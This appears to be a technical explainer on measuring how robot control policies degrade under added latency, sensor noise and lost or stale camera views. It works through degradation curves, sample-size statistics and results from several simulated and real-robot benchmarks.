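A successful demonstration does not show how much delay, noise or missing data a robot can tolerate. To measure this, an engineer adds one of these faults in increasing amounts and records how often the robot still succeeds. A plot of success rate against the amount of the added fault is called a degradation curve.

### A test procedure

1. Log timestamps along the whole sensor pipeline to find the delay and loss that the policy already faces.
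2. Choose one stressor and a physical unit for it, such as milliseconds of delay or millimetres of bias.
3. Add the stressor at the policy's input, on top of the faults that are already there.
4. Run every strength from the same starting states and with the same random seeds.
5. Increase the strength until the robot nearly always fails.
6. Plot the success rate at each strength, with a confidence interval.
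7. Repeat this for the other stressors, then combine them.

The log has to include the model's computing time, because a model's size doesn't predict its speed well. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), which times seven stages of one inference call on small computers suitable for robots, reports that parameter count explains at most 15% of the variation in latency. The number of passes the model makes to generate its actions matters more. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) proposes that the software running a VLA should report every stage's latency, along with the latest observation's timestamp and its permitted age. This would give engineers the baseline without a separate measurement.

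Curves from different systems can't be compared unless they include each system's baseline delay. Suppose a robot's images are 50 ms old when they reach the policy. Adding 100 ms on this robot is equivalent to adding 150 ms in a simulator that delivers images instantly, so both curves should show the total delay.

Reporting delay in physical units matters because the length of a control step differs between robots. Rounding to whole steps also changes the delay. In Chen's tests, for example, real-time chunking's inference time of about 268 ms is rounded up to six steps of 50 ms, or 300 ms.

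When experimenters delay, drop or add noise to observations at the policy's input, the motor controllers and the emergency stop still receive current readings. If the policy also receives timestamps, the program that delays the images should pass on their original capture times. Otherwise the experiment tests how the policy handles false timestamps as well as late images.

Starting states are easy to repeat across conditions in a simulator. Policies that refine random numbers into actions also need the same random numbers in each condition. On a real robot, the engineer can mark where the objects go to repeat the starting state, and alternate between conditions so that a worn gear or a change in the light affects every condition equally.

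Two results are comparable only if the tests used the same rules. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) therefore records the list of episodes, the exact version of the policy, the software versions and the hardware for every run. The time limit is easy to overlook. Chen counts the steps a robot spends waiting for its model towards the limit, while Wen and colleagues don't, so a slow model can make the robot run out of time only in Chen's tests.

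### Reading a degradation curve

Suppose an engineer trains a policy with total delays of up to 150 ms and tests it on a robot whose baseline is 50 ms. These made-up results come from 200 attempts per delay:

| Added delay | Total delay | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 50 ms | 96% | 92–98% |
| 50 ms | 100 ms | 94% | 90–97% |
| 100 ms | 150 ms | 91% | 86–94% |
| 150 ms | 200 ms | 70% | 63–76% |
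| 200 ms | 250 ms | 38% | 32–45% |
| 300 ms | 350 ms | 9% | 6–14% |

The policy was trained on total delays of up to 150 ms, so the curve up to that point shows how well it learned to handle them. The rest of the curve shows how it performs at longer delays than it was trained on. A test that stopped at 100 ms of added delay would miss the steep drop just beyond that point. The table also gives a margin, since success falls to 50% at a total delay of about 230 ms.

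The number of attempts limits how small a difference the curve can show. If half the attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 24 to 76% with 10 attempts, from 43 to 57% with 200 and from 47 to 53% with 1,000. An engineer needs about 22 attempts per condition to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with the same probability requires about 290 per condition, which is easy in a simulator but can take weeks on a robot.

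### Benchmarks that pause the world

Few benchmarks produce curves like this for delay. Most pause the simulator while the policy computes, so computation time doesn't affect the score.

Suites that test robustness can also omit delay and lost frames. *LIBERO-Plus* varies seven things, including lighting, camera position and sensor noise, but neither of these. The visual tests in *RoboPRO*, by Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), are lighting, blur and a random shift of the image by up to 5 pixels. The program draws a new shift for every frame, so this test imitates a shaking camera, not the constant offset of a camera mounted in the wrong place.

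Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDyna*, measured the effects of inference delay that pausing the simulation hides. They tested three models on simulated tasks with moving objects, such as catching a ball that rolls off a ramp. They ran each episode twice from the same seed, once with the world paused during inference and once with it moving.

| | π0.5 | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean inference time | 109 ms | 156 ms | 236 ms |
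| Change in average success when the world keeps moving | −3 points | +1 point | −1 point |
| Episodes with a changed outcome, out of 700 | 85 | 63 | 34 |

Latency changes the outcome of many episodes but barely changes the average success rate, because the losses and gains nearly cancel. π0.5 had a net loss of 3 points, or about 21 episodes, because roughly 53 successes became failures and 32 failures became successes. The model had only about 130 successes with the world paused, so it lost around 40% of them. Li and colleagues suggest that a delay makes the robot act too late in some episodes and corrects the timing of a badly timed action in others.

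Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a policy that starts from random numbers can succeed once and fail the next time under identical conditions. Running the paused version twice would show how many outcomes change without any added latency.

The small change in the averages is also weak evidence of robustness. All three models succeeded in fewer than one in five episodes, so their success rates could not fall far. π0.5 also carried out 50 actions of 60 ms each between images, so its actions were based on images about 1.5 seconds old on average even with the world paused. Another 109 ms made little difference. The effect was larger on tasks with a repeating pattern, where timing mattered most. On these tasks, such as dropping a ball into a wagon of a circling train, π0.5 lost 15 points.

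### The Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to vary delay, noise and sensor failure together, in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. Their software adds adjustable faults to standard simulated tasks. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each combination of algorithm and task used five random seeds and 30,000 episodes.

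Observation delays and action delays of up to 20 steps lowered the scores by similar amounts, as their equivalence would suggest. Delaying the reward did much less harm. On most tasks, the score fell noticeably only when the delay reached about 100 steps.

The suite also tests stuck sensors, which repeat their last value, separately from dropped ones, which send a default value. Brief, rare sticking did less harm than equally brief and rare dropouts, although the policy loses the same information in both cases. This supports holding the last value instead of filling a gap with zeros.

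Dulac-Arnold and colleagues then combined the faults. The easy combination had

- observation and action delays of three steps each, and a reward delay of ten;
- noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on observations and actions;
- a 1% chance per step that a sensor would stick for one step, and the same chance that it would drop out;
- small changes to the physics and ten extra inputs containing only noise.

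Each of these faults alone had left the algorithms close to their best scores. Together they did far more damage, as these average scores for D4PG show:

| | Pole on a cart | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy combination | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium combination | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard combination | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

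Part of the damage occurs because observation and action delays add up. The easy combination has a total delay of six steps, as long as either delay alone in the medium combination. The experiment adds all the faults at once, so the rest of the damage could come from any of the other faults or from how they interact.

Testing every combination of delay, noise and loss would separate their effects. There are eight combinations, so 200 attempts at each makes 1,600. If the faults don't interact, the fraction of the original success rate that remains under several faults should roughly equal the product of the fractions that remain under each one alone. For example, if delay alone leaves 90% and noise alone leaves 90%, both together should leave about 81%. If they left only 50%, that would mean each fault makes the other's effect worse.

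These scores also measure robustness only within the trained range, because the algorithms were trained and tested under the same faults. They show how well an algorithm can learn to walk with a three-step delay, but not what happens to a policy trained without delay when a real robot adds one.

### LIBERO-VPro

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests the opposite case, in which models trained on clean, timely images have to work with faulty ones. Its six models were trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Three are VLAs, and three are world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what to do. The tests cover 40 tasks and about 196,000 simulated episodes. Each model receives images from a third-person camera, which views the whole scene, and from a camera on the robot's wrist.

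| Average success | Clean | One camera stale | One view missing | Brief corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 76.4% |
| π0 | 92.5% | 27.0% | 28.2% | 70.9% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 20.5% | 22.7% | 82.8% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 17.0% | 10.1% | 81.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 34.5% | 21.0% | 67.9% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 16.6% | 18.0% | 86.0% |

In the corruption tests, the timing and frequency of the blacked-out or noisy images varied. Corruption did relatively little harm while the robot was grasping, but usually did more while it was reaching for the object or carrying it. This fits the earlier finding that the harm from a lost observation depends on when it happens.

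*LIBERO-VPro* reports the stale results for each camera as an average over five faults: three fixed delays, a frozen image and a replay of old images. It doesn't report the faults separately, so it doesn't show how performance degrades as the delay grows. Even if every attempt with frozen or replayed images had failed, the average success rate under the three fixed delays would be at most 34% for π0.5 and 58% for LingBot-VA, the best model. These limits apply to the average of the three delays, so the shortest delay could still have been harmless.

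Much of these large losses probably comes from a mismatch between the cameras. In *LIBERO-VPro*, one camera shows the arm in an old position while the other shows it in its current one, a combination that was absent from the models' training. Wen and colleagues found that 200 ms of latency lowered scores by only a few points on nearly static targets, and the objects in LIBERO also stay still. But in their synchronous tests, the arm waited while the model computed, so the image still showed the arm's current position.

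Which camera failed also mattered a great deal:

| Success | Third-person view stale | Wrist view stale | Only third-person view left | Only wrist view left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.2% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| π0 | 32.9% | 21.2% | 7.6% | 48.8% |
| π0.5 | 21.4% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 43.3% |
| FastWAM | 21.7% | 12.4% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| LingBot-VA | 55.8% | 13.3% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| LaWAM | 10.0% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 0.9% |

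Five of the models depend more on the wrist camera, and LaWAM depends more on the third-person one. An engineer with one fast connection and one slow one would want to know which model the robot will run before assigning them to cameras.

### Changes in the middle of a task

A sensor can also fail after the robot has started. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes. The two episodes in a pair have the same starting state, random seed and actions until the robot's hand comes close to an object. One episode then continues normally. In the other, one thing changes, such as the target's position, the lighting, the camera's viewpoint or the amount of noise in the images.

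The change lowered success by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Moved objects and altered camera images lowered success the most. For example, FastWAM's success fell from 43.4% to 0.3% when image noise began.

The percentage-point loss can make a weak policy look robust. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, 11.0, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of the normal episodes. The change made it fail in 56.1% of the episodes it would otherwise have solved, the largest share of any policy. MolmoAct2 lost 13.4 points but failed in only 20.8% of such episodes. Both the point loss and the share of otherwise solved episodes that fail are therefore worth reporting.

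Pairing the episodes also reduces the number needed. MolmoAct2 succeeded in both episodes of 5,091 pairs and failed in both episodes of 1,309. Only the other 1,600 pairs had different outcomes under the two conditions, with 1,336 successes lost and 264 gained. The 95% margin of error on the drop in success rate, calculated from the pairs, is about ±0.9 percentage points. With two independent sets of episodes, it would be about ±1.35 points, and the experiment would have needed roughly twice as many episodes for the same precision.

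Moving the camera resembles adding a constant bias, and the effect depended on when the camera moved. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of episodes with the original camera position, 12.4% when the camera moved during the task and 1.3% when it had moved before the start. For π0.5, the figures were 79.5%, 55.3% and 51.3%. When the camera moved during the task, the robot had already made some progress, so a test that adds a bias halfway through can underestimate the harm from a camera that was misplaced from the start.

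#### Looking more often

Zhang and colleagues tested whether policies recover better when they receive new images more often. Four policies carried out between 2 and 16 actions before receiving new images. At all 18 settings, success was still 11.1 to 23.0 points lower with a change than without one.

Giving a policy new images more often sometimes lowered its success rate. In episodes with a change during the task, X-VLA succeeded 10.8% of the time when it received a new image after every 2 actions and 39.2% when it received one after every 16. However, Zhang and colleagues also shortened X-VLA's action chunks to match the interval between images, so the shorter chunks may explain the poor result, rather than the more frequent images. FastWAM's chunks stayed the same length, and it performed best with 8 actions between images.

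Actions chosen before the scene changed can't explain all of the failures. In the main experiment, π0.5 typically carried out only two more actions before it received an image of the changed scene. A new image helps only if the policy can use it, and these policies had little training on such changes. A program that detected and repaired noisy images helped a little, raising X-VLA's success after the onset of noise from 40.7% to 47.7% without retraining.

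### When a flat curve means that the policy ignores its camera

A policy that ignores its camera isn't affected by camera faults, so its degradation curve is flat. It reaches for the place where the object was in training and succeeds as long as the object is there.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that some well-known models with over 90% success on the standard LIBERO tasks moved along nearly the same path when the target object was missing or the instruction was nonsense. Hiding the object from such a model would hardly lower its success rate on those tasks.

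*LIBERO-VPro* tests policies both with the target object hidden and with it moved. When a program hid some or all of the target in the images, π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 91.3%. When the target was somewhere else and a different object stood in its usual place, their success fell to 22.3% and 4.3%. The robot often went to the usual place and touched the wrong object. The high scores under masking therefore come at least partly from memorized positions rather than robustness to occlusion.

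The models make at least some use of their images, since a missing view did so much harm. They seem to use them largely to follow the robot's own gripper. In tests that hid parts of the area where the gripper meets the object, hiding the gripper harmed all six models the most.

A success rate that stays flat as faults get worse can mean that the robot is ignoring its sensors. To rule this out, an engineer should vary the object's position widely in every test, including the one without faults. If the robot still finds the object, it must be using its sensors, and a flat curve is then evidence of robustness. A test with no camera images also gives a useful baseline. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time without images, a 65% success rate under a severe fault is close to the worst possible result.

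### How well simulated results predict hardware

*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 attempts on a real Franka arm, ten for each combination of model, task and condition. In one task the robot picks up an object and places it elsewhere, and in the other, called Move, it only has to shift an object. In the stale condition, the model always received the third-person image from the previous replanning cycle.

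| Successes out of ten | Clean | Third-person view stale | Third-person view black |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pick and place | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| π0.5, Move | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| LaWAM, pick and place | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| LaWAM, Move | 8 | 4 | 0 |

π0.5's fall from 10 successes to 2 is convincing, since chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. LaWAM's fall from 8 to 4 on the Move task is uncertain, since a difference that large would appear about one time in six if the delay had no effect. With ten attempts, the 95% interval is 49 to 94% for a score of 80% and 17 to 69% for a score of 40%. π0.5's perfect score on the Move task doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

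Stale and missing views can do serious harm both in simulation and on real robots, but the amount of harm differs. With only its wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 43.3% of attempts in simulation and in one of 20 on the real arm. The real tasks were different, so the gap doesn't come only from the simulator, but an engineer who relied on the simulated figure would have greatly overestimated the policy's success on the real tasks.

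Simulation can also rank policies in the wrong order. On the four-legged Laikago, some of the policies that tolerated the most latency in simulation failed on the real robot for other reasons, while less tolerant ones worked. The table tennis policies tested on the real robot had all done very well in simulation, but some played very poorly on the robot.

Some researchers now replace the physics simulator with a video model, which generates the images a robot would see after each action. They check such a model by comparing its ranking of several policies with the ranking on real robots. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that the agreement depends on which policies are compared, because a model tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that reaches unfamiliar states. According to *RoboWorld* (2026), researchers have not yet studied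 thoroughly how well these rankings match real ones across varied tasks, and the video model's errors can build up over a long episode. A policy whose images arrive late or not at all is likely to reach unfamiliar states, so a few dozen attempts on the real robot are still the safer check for these faults.
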